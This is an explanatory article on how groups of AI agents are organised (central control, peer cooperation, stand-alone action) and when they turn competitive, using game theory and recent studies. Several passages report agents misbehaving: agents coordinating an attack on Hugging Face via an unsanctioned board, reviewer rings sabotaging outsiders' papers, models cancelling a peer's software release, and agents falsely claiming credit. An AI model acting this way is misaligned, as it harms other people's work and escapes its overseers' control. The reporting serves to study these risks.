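# Coordination structures for groups of AI agents: central control, peer cooperation and uncoordinated action

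## Agents, shared environments and conflicting interests

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts in pursuit of a goal. People increasingly run agents in groups, for example to write one piece of software together or to trade with each other in a market. Every group has a coordination structure, which determines who decides, who communicates with whom and how separate actions combine. One controller can run the group, the agents can adjust to one another as peers, or each can act alone in an environment that the others are also changing. Agents can end up gaining at one another's expense under any of these structures. Whether they do depends a good deal on what each agent knows, how much its work relies on the others', and what its goal is.

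### What a language-model agent is

Most of today's agents have a large language model at their centre, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. A model on its own cannot open a file or spend money. Ordinary software around it does that, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, the programming agent of the company OpenAI. The software first assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web search. It sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to display the contents of a file. In the second case the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole thing back. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces a final message, and that message may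 be a single line, because the main product is often the set of files that the agent changed along the way. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* has a shorter definition to the same effect: language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". (Anthropic develops the Claude models.)

A model's context is the text it receives at a given step. The model keeps no memory between requests, so Codex resends the conversation history with each one. The context window limits how much text a request can hold, and when a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. An agent therefore works from what its model learned in training and what is currently in the context, and information in the context is easily lost. Anthropic reports that models also recall details less accurately as the context fills up. For this reason, engineers often give part of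 a job to a sub-agent with a clean context, which may process tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) but returns only a summary of one or two thousand to the main agent.

### Two copies of one model

A trained model is a large file of numbers, and its owner can run many copies at the same time. The copies are identical, but they usually have different contexts, which is enough to make them behave as separate agents.

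In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes setting 16 copies of Claude to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. No copy directed the others, and each session started with no memory of earlier ones. As long as there were many unrelated failing tests, each copy could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, was one giant task, so every copy hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes. Using the same model for every agent didn't help and may have made the problem worse. Carlini notes that a copy mostly picks up the next most obvious problem, which is likely to be the same for all of them.

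Those 16 copies shared one goal, but the agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had different ones. The company interviewed 69 of its employees about things they wanted to buy and sell, turned each interview into standing instructions for an agent, and let the agents trade for the employees with a budget of $100 each. In the run whose trades the employees then carried out, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The same model therefore negotiated both sides of each deal, with the seller's instructions in one context and the buyer's in another. In one sale, the seller's agent suggested $75 for an old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65.

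Counting AI agents is related to the philosophical question of which entity would count as a mind, if language models have minds at all. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) finds that the literature leans towards the "virtual instance", the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. The paper supports this view by noting that a model stores internal results for each earlier token and uses them to process the next one, so the steps of a conversation are far more closely connected than the written transcript suggests. It leaves the question open and proposes two rival candidates based on the persona a model adopts.

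Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, want a way of counting AIs that courts could use, and they count by goals. Suppose Anna always gets the blame when either she or her twin, Betty, does wrong. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna won't restrain Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's misdeeds. Only a penalty on both will then deter them, so the law should treat the pair as one agent.

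By that test, Carlini's 16 copies look like one agent and the 69 traders look like 69 separate agents. The test may suit a court, but it is too coarse for studying coordination, because Carlini's copies still wrecked each other's work even though they shared a goal. It is more useful to treat anything that chooses its own actions based on its own context as an agent, and then to ask separately whether the agents' goals agree.

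### How one agent's work depends on another's

Separate agents interfere with each other only if their tasks depend on one another. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two developers at one company, each with a coding agent. One developer wants a customer list sorted without regard to capital letters, and the other wants an option to sort it in descending order. Both agents need to change the same line in the same file. Each can rewrite the line correctly for its own request, but whichever version survives will lack the other feature.

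The two agents may also share a budget. If the company allows $100 a day for test runs, the second agent can spend only what the first leaves, even if they never edit the same file. The agents may also need each other's output. Suppose the first agent writes a function that looks up customers, and the second builds a screen that displays the result. If the function returns a plain list but the screen requires a dictionary (a set of labelled entries), the program fails even though each part works by itself.

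Programmers combine separate edits with merge tools, which report a conflict when two people have changed the same lines in different ways, but they miss many incompatible edits. In one case from *CooperBench* (2026), one agent added two functions to a module while another rewrote a class in the same region. The merge reported no conflicts, but the first agent's functions were missing from the result. The agents had exchanged messages about their edits, and one had predicted that the changes would combine cleanly.

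Mediratta and colleagues measured how much dependencies between tasks hurt agents' performance. They assembled 155 pairs of programming tasks. In a "contradictory" pair, both tasks change the same code in ways that no mechanical merge can combine, although a single solution to both exists. In a "complementary" pair, the code for the two tasks has to use the same interface, as in the example of the list and the dictionary. They left out pairs that don't interact, such as changing a version number and setting a memory limit elsewhere, because those need no real coordination. On 85 of the pairs, they compared one Claude Opus 4.8 agent that received both tasks with two copies that received one task each and had no information about each other.

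| Kind of pair | One agent with both tasks | Two unaware copies |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 62% | 16% |
| Complementary | 86% | 57% |

The figures are the share of pairs in which the final program satisfied both requests. The single agent has an advantage because it reads both requests before it starts, so the gap largely reflects the effect of splitting that knowledge between two contexts. Weak programming explains little of it. When the agents could check their work against the tests for their own tasks, the single agent's success on contradictory pairs rose to 98%, while the two copies reached only 38%. Across the set-ups in which agents worked in parallel, in 58% of the failures on contradictory pairs, each agent's half passed its own tests but no combination of the halves passed the joint tests.

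### Payoffs and interests

None of the coding agents had anything to gain from another's failure. The same was usually true in distributed artificial intelligence, the field where the study of such groups began. It took shape in the mid-1970s, and its researchers typically split one problem among several components that all served the same goal, so the hard questions were how to divide the problem and how to combine the partial answers. The field of multi-agent systems grew out of this work and dropped the assumption of a common goal. Its agents may have different owners, who want different things, so researchers needed a way to represent what each agent stands to gain, which game theory already had.

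*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of a game. A game has a set of players, a set of strategies open to each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of strategies. A player's payoff therefore depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. For a language-model agent, the payoff measures how well an outcome serves the goal the agent actually pursues. Saying that the agent "prefers" one outcome to another means only that the first has a higher payoff, and implies nothing about feelings.

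Agents' payoffs can be related in three ways. In a common-interest situation, they rise and fall together. The choice between a list and a dictionary is an example if both agents care only about whether the program runs. Each gets 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. In a zero-sum situation, one side's gain equals the other's loss. Dividing the $100 budget is an example if each agent's score is the money it secures minus the $50 it would get from an even split. If one agent secures $60, it scores +10 and the other scores −10.

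Most real cases are mixed-motive, with some interests shared and some opposed. The folding bike sale is an example. If the seller would have accepted $50 and the buyer would have paid $80, any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, but each extra dollar on the price goes from the buyer to the seller. (These limits are invented; the agents' real ones are unknown.) Hao and colleagues call systems with aligned goals "cooperative", but agents whose payoffs align can still fail to act cooperatively.

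### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can raise its own payoff by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. With two players, write u₁(s, t) for the first player's payoff when the first plays s and the second plays t, and u₂(s, t) for the second player's. The pair (s, t) is an equilibrium if

u₁(s, t) ≥ u₁(s′, t) for every alternative s′, and u₂(s, t) ≥ u₂(s, t′) for every alternative t′.

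A set of choices is an equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing its own choice alone, whether or not the outcome is good. In the interface example, "both use a list" and "both use a dictionary" are equally good equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each agent picks at random with even odds. Either choice then gives an agent an expected payoff of one half, so neither can do better by changing, but the program still fails half the time. This is miscoordination, a poor joint outcome without any conflict of interest. One reliable message ("I'm returning a list") is enough to prevent it, provided the other agent reads it in time and acts on it.

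### The prisoner's dilemma

Some situations are harder to fix, such as when two agents, A and B, share a test server. Each can cooperate by running only the tests it needs, or defect by flooding the queue with every test it has. If both cooperate, both finish on time and get 3. If only one defects, it finishes early and gets 5, while the other misses its deadline and gets 0. If both defect, the server becomes very slow and each gets 1. The first number in each cell is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's.

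| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting in both cases, so A defects. B faces the same payoffs and also defects. Each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

Defection is the better choice for A however much it trusts B. Suppose A expects B to cooperate with probability p. A's expected payoff is 3p if it cooperates and 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, if it defects. Defecting is better by p + 1, which is at least 1 and is largest when A is certain that B will cooperate. For the same reason, a promise doesn't help by itself. An agent that believes the other's promise still does better by defecting, unless breaking its own promise would lower its payoff, in which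 case the payoffs in the table were wrong.

Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium. If both agents cooperate, either can gain 2 by defecting, and if only one defects, the other can gain 1 by defecting too. The game is not zero-sum, because the joint total is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one defects and 2 when both do. This analysis applies to a single encounter, and repeated play can change the agents' incentives.

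A change in what the agents pursue can do this too. Hao and colleagues write a mixed-motive payoff as a weighted sum, α times the agent's private payoff plus (1 − α) times a payoff shared by the whole team. At α = 1 each agent counts only its own result, so the payoffs are those in the table. At α = 0 the agents are like the twins who are happy if either succeeds. If the team payoff is the average of the two numbers in a cell, defecting against a cooperator is worth 2.5 + 2.5α, and cooperating is worth 3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 2.5 − 2.5α, and defecting is worth 1. When α is above 0.6, defection is therefore the better choice whatever the other agent does. Between 0.2 and 0.6, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other. Cooperation is always the better choice only when α is below 0.2, which means the team payoff has more than four fifths of the weight.

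## Three ways to organise a group of agents

In the test-server example, A and B each chose alone. Their owners could change that without changing either agent's goals. A third agent could assign time on the server, or A and B could share a calendar. Each of these arrangements is a different coordination structure.

Under central control, one agent, called the controller or orchestrator, divides the work, assigns it to the other agents and accepts or rejects their results. On the test server, the controller would ask A and B which tests they need and give each a slot. The other agents still choose the steps within their tasks, and they might never communicate with each other.

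In peer cooperation, agents adjust to one another through messages or shared records, without a controller. A might tell B that it runs its tests on the hour, and B might then choose the half-hour. Stand-alone agents share an environment but have no arrangement for adjusting to one another. Each submits tests on its own schedule, perhaps without knowing that the other exists, and the server's queue determines when the tests run.

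| | Who decides | Who communicates with whom | How results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | The controller assigns tasks | The controller with each worker | The controller accepts, rejects and assembles |
| Peer cooperation | Each agent, in light of what the others do | Agents with each other, directly or through shared records | By agreement, or by a rule they all follow |
| Stand-alone action | Each agent alone | Nobody | The actions simply add up in the environment |

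Mediratta and colleagues use a more detailed description that also covers when each agent acts and what it can see of the others' work. Both can matter a lot. For example, two agents that take turns editing the same files, each starting from the other's finished version, can adjust to one another without exchanging messages.

People use the word "swarm" both for thousands of agents under a central planner and for groups with no controller, so the word alone doesn't show how a group is organised.

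### The structures in symbols

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write an agent system as

S = (A, E, C, Ω).

A is the set of agents and E is the environment they share. C is the communication topology, a list of the pairs of agents that can exchange messages. Ω is the orchestration policy, which covers how the agents' outputs combine, whether an orchestrator can override a worker, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when the group stops.

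Each agent runs the loop described earlier. At step t, agent i chooses an action xᵢ(t) based on its history hᵢ(t), and the environment returns an observation oᵢ(t):

xᵢ(t) = πᵢ(hᵢ(t)), oᵢ(t) = E(xᵢ(t)), hᵢ(t+1) = hᵢ(t) ⊕ (xᵢ(t), oᵢ(t)).

The language model supplies the decision function πᵢ, and ⊕ denotes appending the new action and observation to the history. The environment also has a state, so the same command can return a different result after another agent has acted. Agents can therefore affect one another even if C is empty.

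With a₀ as the orchestrator and a₁ to aₙ as the other agents, the structures look like this:

| Structure | Topology C | Policy Ω |
|---|---|---|
| Central control | (a₀, aᵢ) for every worker i | Hierarchical: a₀ directs the rounds of work |
| Peer cooperation | (aᵢ, aⱼ) for every i ≠ j | Consensus, after rounds of debate |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator's links plus some links between workers | Hierarchical, with exchange between workers |
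| Stand-alone action | Empty | None |

The last row isn't in Kim and colleagues' scheme. Their nearest equivalent, which they call "independent", links every agent to an aggregator that joins the outputs without comparing them. Their groups had to return one answer to one task, whereas stand-alone agents may have no joint output. The row for peers shows only one version of peer cooperation. Peers can also have fewer links or work through a shared file.

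If every pair of agents is linked, the number of links grows roughly with the square of the group's size. An orchestrator with n workers needs n links, while n fully connected peers need n(n − 1)/2. That is 10 links versus 45 when n = 10, and 100 versus 4,950 when n = 100.

The topology alone doesn't show who is in charge. If ten agents send all their messages through a hub that only forwards them, C is a star, as it is under central control, but the agents are peers. Conversely, ten agents might all be able to message one another while one of them assigns the work. Kim and colleagues therefore distinguish communication (passing messages) from coordination (directing what the agents do).

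*Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes a hybrid in which central control and peer cooperation are hard to separate. Its agents run on a timetable and share a board of issues and proposed code changes. Some agents look for faults and post them, others post fixes, and others review the fixes. A manager agent steers the work through the same board by assigning tasks and adjusting schedules. Without the manager, the other agents could presumably still find work on the board, but none would balance one objective against another.

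### Coupling, interests and ownership

Closely connected work doesn't necessarily need a controller, and separate jobs may still need one. Coupling is the degree to which one component's result depends on what another does. A component is any intelligent part of a larger system, whether or not it has a goal of its own. In the earlier coding examples, the version number and the memory limit are uncoupled, the function and the screen are coupled, and two rewrites of the same line are more tightly coupled.

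The 16 copies of Claude that wrote a compiler were peers doing tightly coupled work. Carlini explains that a copy claimed a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder. If two copies claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to choose another. This didn't help when the whole Linux kernel became one task, so Carlini had an existing compiler, GCC, build a random majority of the kernel's files and left only the rest to Claude's compiler. Each copy could then look for bugs in different files. This reduced the coupling while keeping the copies as peers. Some coupling remained because certain pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and the copies had to track those down as well. The finished compiler could build a working kernel.

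A controller can just as well run loosely coupled work. On financial-analysis questions, Kim and colleagues' orchestrator had its workers collect different kinds of information in parallel, and one worker's search had little effect on another's. (Whether a controller improves the results is a separate matter, and it varied greatly by task.)

The structure also doesn't determine whether the agents' interests agree. Carlini's copies and the agents that haggled over the folding bike were all peers, but the copies shared a goal while the haggling agents had opposing interests in the price. A controller's workers can have conflicting goals too, for instance if each one's score depends only on its own task. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, points out that the new protocols for connecting agents provide channels but don't specify what agents should communicate or why they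 would choose to. "Peer cooperation" therefore means that agents adjust to one another, and doesn't imply goodwill.

Ownership is a third matter, separate from how the agents divide their work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 agents worked on the equations of fluid flow under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. This identifies who governed the group, but not whether one agent assigned work to the others or they divided it among themselves.

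Separate ownership makes central control harder to arrange. Mediratta and colleagues call a group "multi-agent by necessity" when its requests come from different people, because someone would have to collect all the requests before one orchestrator could plan for them. That is feasible for two developers, but with thousands the orchestrator becomes a bottleneck and a single point of failure. Still, two companies can agree to share an orchestrator, and one company can let all its agents work as peers.

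### Hard cases

An ant that finds food lays a trail of pheromone, a scented chemical, on its way home. Other ants follow the trail and strengthen it if it leads to food. No ant directs the colony or sends a message to another. This is stigmergy, coordination through traces that actions leave in a shared medium. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) traces the term to the biologist Grassé. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) sets out a standard analysis with four parts: an agent, a medium, a trace, and a stimulation rule that links the trace to later actions. The trace can be a separate marker, such as pheromone, or the work itself, as when a half-built column in a termite mound prompts termites to finish it. Swarm robotics similarly builds groups of many simple robots that follow local rules without a controller, and some researchers in the field use such traces to help robots cover an area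 together.

An ant colony is a case of peer cooperation even though C is empty, because the trail serves as a shared record. Stand-alone agents also leave traces. If A floods the test server, B sees a longer queue and may finish later, but B has no rule for using the queue length to fit its work around A's. If both agents held back whenever the queue grew long, the queue would serve the same purpose as a pheromone trail, and they would be peers. This fits Malone and Crowston's older definition of coordination as managing dependencies between activities.

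Language-model agents can make this change without anyone intending it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four agents were given short arithmetic tasks and a shared store for notes. The instructions presented the store as the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and multiply the sum by a second number it could not calculate. Another agent could calculate that second number, 39, by adding up the digits of 659838, but it lacked the 34. Each agent saved its own sum, checked the store again, found the other's sum and submitted the product, 1,326.

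When the two agents shared a store, both answered correctly in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in a second version of the experiment that another researcher built independently. When their stores were private, they never both answered correctly. Whether agents read each other's entries also depended on an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. With that instruction, agents running one OpenAI model read each other's entries in all 50 runs. Without it, they did so in 1 of 50, in both versions of the experiment.

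The other two agents in the run above had unrelated number sequences to continue, and both saved their answers under the same name. One of them read the other's answer, 77, noted that it was wrong for its own task and submitted 52. Information passed between them, but they had nothing to coordinate because neither task depended on the other.

Anyone setting up the four agents from these instructions would probably have called them stand-alone, yet two of them worked as peers. The same thing has happened outside experiments, on a far larger scale. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Redwood Research, a safety research group, counted about 1,200 agents on the board.

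A centrally controlled group can also use a shared record. In a classical blackboard system, specialist programs read from and write to a common space, but a control component decides which program acts next. Lütje distinguishes a blackboard from a stigmergic medium by the presence of this component.

Voting is another case that is hard to classify. Suppose five agents answer a question separately and a program returns the most common answer. The program discards minority answers, but it doesn't divide or assign work, and no agent changes what it does because of another. They are best described as stand-alone agents whose answers are combined by an outside rule. They would become peers if the program showed them the tally and asked them to try again. If a model instead read the answers and sent the weak ones back for more work, that model would be a controller.

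Markets contain two structures at once. A buyer and a seller adjust to each other through offers, so they are peers with partly opposed interests. Two buyers who never meet may still raise the price for each other, but they are stand-alone agents if neither takes the other into account. It is often clearer to ask about the structure between particular agents than about that of the whole market.

Finally, a group may have a controller that the workers ignore. If changing the controller's instructions wouldn't change what the workers do, the group isn't under central control. The workers are peers if they adjust to one another, and otherwise they are stand-alone. A group of nominal peers can also acquire a controller without anyone appointing one. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues warn in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* that a modular system can become a "de facto monolith" when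 one part has enough capability, information and power to dictate to the rest.

### When a group counts as one agent

If a controller's workers do exactly as it directs, outsiders may have no reason to count them separately. People already talk about companies this way. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) recounts the philosopher Peter French's argument that a corporation's internal decision structure lets us redescribe what its members do as something the corporation intends. An orchestrator and its policy Ω look like such a structure. Velasquez objects that a group has intentions only in an "as-if" sense, meaning that we may speak as though it had them, by analogy with people or because it is legally convenient.

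In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) avoid the dispute about intentions by treating a group as one agent if modelling it as a single entity that rationally pursues some goal predicts its behaviour well. Their first example is the actor-critic design, a common way to train AI systems by reward. The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward accurately. Although neither aims at the reward itself, Jørgensen and colleagues prove that one agent maximising the reward is a valid simplified model of the pair.

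Their second example is a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by modelling each country as one agent. They compared the errors with those of a baseline that assumed nothing had changed. The single-agent model's error was 89% lower than the baseline's when countries chose the median vote, but 9% higher when a randomly drawn citizen decided for the whole country.

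That second figure is a problem for the idea that tight control makes a group one agent. A dictator centralises decisions completely, but if the dictator is a different person each time, the country has no steady goal from which to predict its choices. The same would presumably apply to an orchestrator whose priorities changed with each new context.

Structure isn't sufficient among peers either. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate or see each other's guesses, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they have to behave differently from one another. One of Riedl's tests for a group that is more than a collection of individuals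 is whether

I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) > 0,

where V is the group's error, Xₖ is how far agent k's guess is from an equal share of the target, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The result is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do when their information is added up. (It can be negative even in an integrated group, because the sum counts information that several agents share more than once.)

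Riedl used several such tests. With plain instructions, the groups showed patterns over time but little alignment between agents. When each agent had a persona and was told to think about what the others might do, the agents developed stable, complementary differences that served the goal. The channels and the rule for combining guesses were the same in both cases, so how unified a group is depends on more than its structure.

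Counting a controlled group as one agent also has a practical drawback. As with Carlini's copies, a single-agent model leaves out the gaps between the members' contexts. Hyland and colleagues add that if engineers can trace a failure to one component, they can fix that component without disturbing the rest.

A customer who negotiates with a company's group of agents mainly needs to predict what the group will offer, and doesn't have to repair it. The customer can treat the group as one agent if that predicts its offers well enough.

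### How groups change structure

Designers sometimes change a group's structure because the first one fails. At Cursor, which makes programming tools, engineers began with equal agents that claimed tasks in a shared file. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that some agents updated the file without following the locking rule and that none took responsibility for the hard problems. The engineers then appointed planners to create tasks, workers to carry them out and a judge to decide after each cycle whether to continue. They also tried an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented. The group moved from peer cooperation to central control while its general purpose stayed the same, though this is the company's own account and includes no controlled comparison.

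A controller's failure can move a group the other way. Under central control, every link in C includes a₀, so if the orchestrator crashes, C becomes empty. The workers may carry on with their last instructions, but only as stand-alone agents. In a hybrid, the links between workers survive, and the group can continue as peers if the workers know enough about the overall task. That may be the main reason to maintain those links while the controller is working normally.

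Groups also gain and lose members. In *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks*, Sifakis, Li and colleagues (2025) expect such systems, including self-managing telephone networks, to create and delete agents while running and sometimes to change their architecture. A new agent is hardest to absorb when it belongs to someone else. Suppose one company's orchestrator manages every change to a shared program, and a second company then sends in its own coding agent. The orchestrator still controls its own workers but has no authority over the new agent. The two sides act as stand-alone agents until they detect each other, and become peers once they start exchanging messages, even though one side is a centrally controlled group. To put everything back under one controller, the companies would have to agree on whose requests the controller puts first when it can't satisfy both.

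## What it means for a group to turn competitive

Two companies that disagree about whose requests come first have opposed interests, but their agents may still take turns on the shared program without trouble. Competition begins when an agent advances its own local objective by leaving another agent with less. (A local objective is what a single agent in fact pursues, whatever its instructions say.)

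Suppose agent A takes action x when it could have taken x′. A competes with B if

U_A(x) > U_A(x′) and U_B(x) < U_B(x′),

and A's gain comes from B's loss. U_A and U_B are the two agents' expected payoffs, based on the information in A's context, so an agent can compete because of a false belief. On the test server, x is flooding the queue and x′ is running only the necessary tests. If B holds back, flooding raises A's payoff from 3 to 5 and cuts B's from 3 to 0. A group turns competitive when its members make such choices regularly.

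The condition about where the gain comes from separates competition from free-riding. If A and B both need a set of tests and A leaves B to write them all, A is better off and B is worse off, so both inequalities hold. But A's gain is the effort it saves, and it still needs B to succeed. When A floods the server, by contrast, it gains the server time that B loses.

The same incentive can produce both free-riding and competition. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson expects free-riding and deceptive claims of credit if developers train agents by rewarding each for its apparent contribution to a joint task. An agent free-rides if it does nothing, but it competes with another agent if it takes credit for that agent's work.

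### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies group failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how much the agents' objectives overlap.

| Failure | Do people want cooperation? | Agents' objectives | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Yes | The same, or nearly | The agents fall short of the best joint result |
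| Conflict | Yes | Partly different | The agents miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none |
| Collusion | No | Often partly different, sometimes shared | The agents cooperate anyway |

A driving simulation illustrates miscoordination. One model was trained on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Together they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, although neither car gained anything by blocking the road. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

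Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any mixed-motive outcome off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no agent can do better without another doing worse. Mutual defection on the test server is off the frontier, because both agents would prefer 3 to 1. But if A floods the queue while B holds back, the payoffs of 5 and 0 are on the frontier, because any improvement for B would leave A worse off. By their definition, this is competition but not conflict. A fight over how to split a fixed $100 isn't conflict either, because every complete split is on the frontier. They deliberately leave out zero-sum situations like this one when cooperation is the aim.

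Conflict can also occur without competition. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), personal assistants for different users edited a shared food order or booking. In 94–99% of completed episodes, one user's special request had been sent to the agent that finalised the order, but the request was in that agent's context in only 47–67%. If another order would have suited someone better and nobody worse, the result counts as conflict because the users' goals differed. The cause may still have been a message that arrived too late, as in miscoordination.

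The boundary between the same objectives and different ones is also vague. Hammond and colleagues treat two cars as having approximately the same objective if avoiding a crash matters far more to each than getting slightly ahead. They give no cut-off, but the payoffs can determine one. In the test-server game with a partly shared payoff, the cut-off was a private weight of one fifth. Below that weight, the agents' objectives still differ, but not enough to give either agent a reason to defect.

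Some agents can also collude with each other while competing against the rest, so an observer who looked only at the colluding agents would miss the competition. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) describes a simulation of scientific peer review with 50 language-model agents, including two rings of five that could favour their own members' papers. In two versions of the simulation, ring members running a DeepSeek model took 75% and 80% of their opportunities to sabotage outsiders' papers, compared with 12% and 20% for reviewers outside the rings.

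### Competition that a designer wants

Drissen and Engelen (2024), in *Putting yourself on the line*, call an arrangement competitive when its rules set out how participants can win a prized status or other scarce goods. They have jobs, grants and university admissions in mind, but the definition also covers auctions and tournaments between AI agents. The agents in these contests gain at one another's expense, but someone chose the rules so that the contest would serve the group objective, the measure by which people judge the outcome for the whole group. For example, an auction can direct a scarce resource to the agent that values it most.

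Debate is another example, since a model that looks for mistakes in its rivals' answers may improve the final answer. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this benefit survives harsher incentives. Four models debated under ordinary instructions, and then again after being told that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform. When the models wrote persuasive essays, the harsher instructions lowered the score for factual accuracy from 0.50 to 0.26. A score for behaviour such as boasting and personal attacks rose from 0.27 to 1.18.

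Adding a judge that gave fair comments on the task reduced the behaviour score to 0.71 and brought factual accuracy back up to 0.36. On difficult search questions, however, the same kind of judge improved the agents' behaviour but cut the share of correct answers from 20% to 10%. A designer therefore has to measure the result of a contest directly rather than infer it from how the agents behave.

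### Conditions that favour competition

*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey, links competition among language-model agents to limited resources and conflicting goals. When there is enough of a resource for everyone, one agent can take its share without depriving the others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that had to get jobs through a system of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. In one run they submitted 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

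Incompatible instructions can cause competition even when resources are plentiful, as when Anthropic told three copies of a model to convert the same program into three different languages. False beliefs about others' intentions can intensify the competition. In this case, the copies quickly mistook each other's changes for deliberate obstruction.

Rewards for relative performance give an agent a reason to harm a peer even if its own work doesn't benefit. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, had two copies of a model prepare separate software releases on a shared platform. Each copy had its own assigned release but could also cancel the other's jobs. If S₁ is an agent's own score out of 100 and S₂ is its peer's, the agent's reward was

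R = (1 − λ)S₁ + λ(50 + (S₁ − S₂)/2).

The agent's reward depends only on its own score when λ = 0, and only on the difference between its score and its peer's when λ = 1. At λ = 1, cutting the peer's score from 100 to 0 adds 50 to the agent's reward even if its own score stays the same.

Kanchi ran 52 episodes per model in each condition. The table shows how many episodes had the model interfere with the peer's release when the prompt listed that as an option.

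| Model | Own performance, consequence unstated | Relative performance, consequence unstated | Relative performance, consequence stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 20 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 3 | 48 |

When the consequence was unstated, the rise from the first column to the second was statistically reliable only for Claude Sonnet 4.5. No agent interfered when the prompt left the action off the list, although the tool was still available. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never interfered in 100 episodes with the same opportunity. Relative rewards therefore create a motive to interfere, but whether an agent acts on it depends partly on the model and on how the software presents the agent's options.

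### Can agents with the same objective compete?

It may seem that a designer can rule out competition by giving every agent the same objective. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every agent in the group has the same instruction.
2. Agents with the same instruction have the same local objective.
3. Agents with the same local objective have no opposed interests.
4. Agents compete only if they have opposed interests.
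5. Therefore, the agents in this group don't compete.

The conclusion follows from the premises. A designer can give every agent the same instruction. If "the same local objective" means that every outcome has the same payoff for all agents, then their interests are not opposed. The weak points are the assumption that agents with the same instruction have the same objective and the claim that competition requires opposed interests.

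An instruction such as "finish your task by noon" gives each agent a different goal, because "your task" refers to a different task for each. A's payoff is F_A, which is 1 if A's task gets finished and 0 if it doesn't, and B's payoff is F_B, defined in the same way. If the server has time for only one task, one agent can succeed only if the other fails. Hammond and colleagues make the same distinction using a prize. Two agents that each want to win it have symmetric objectives, whereas members of a team that wins or loses together have identical ones.

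The best fix is to reword the instruction. If both agents are told to finish as many of the group's tasks as possible, each has the payoff F_A + F_B and no reason to compete for the last slot. Hammond and colleagues point out that it is easier for designers to give AI agents exactly the same goal than for people to come to share one. *The Energy Society* (2026) provides some evidence that the wording matters. In its simulation, where agents earn energy by doing jobs, agents with an individual objective were less willing than agents with a shared one to revise their plans after seeing others' recommendations.

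Still, rewording the instruction may not change how an agent behaves. An agent usually knows its own task in detail and the others' only in outline, so it may treat finishing its own task as the best way to help the group. It would then behave much as if its payoff were F_A. Before relying on rewording, a designer has to check what the agents do when helping a peer means leaving their own task unfinished.

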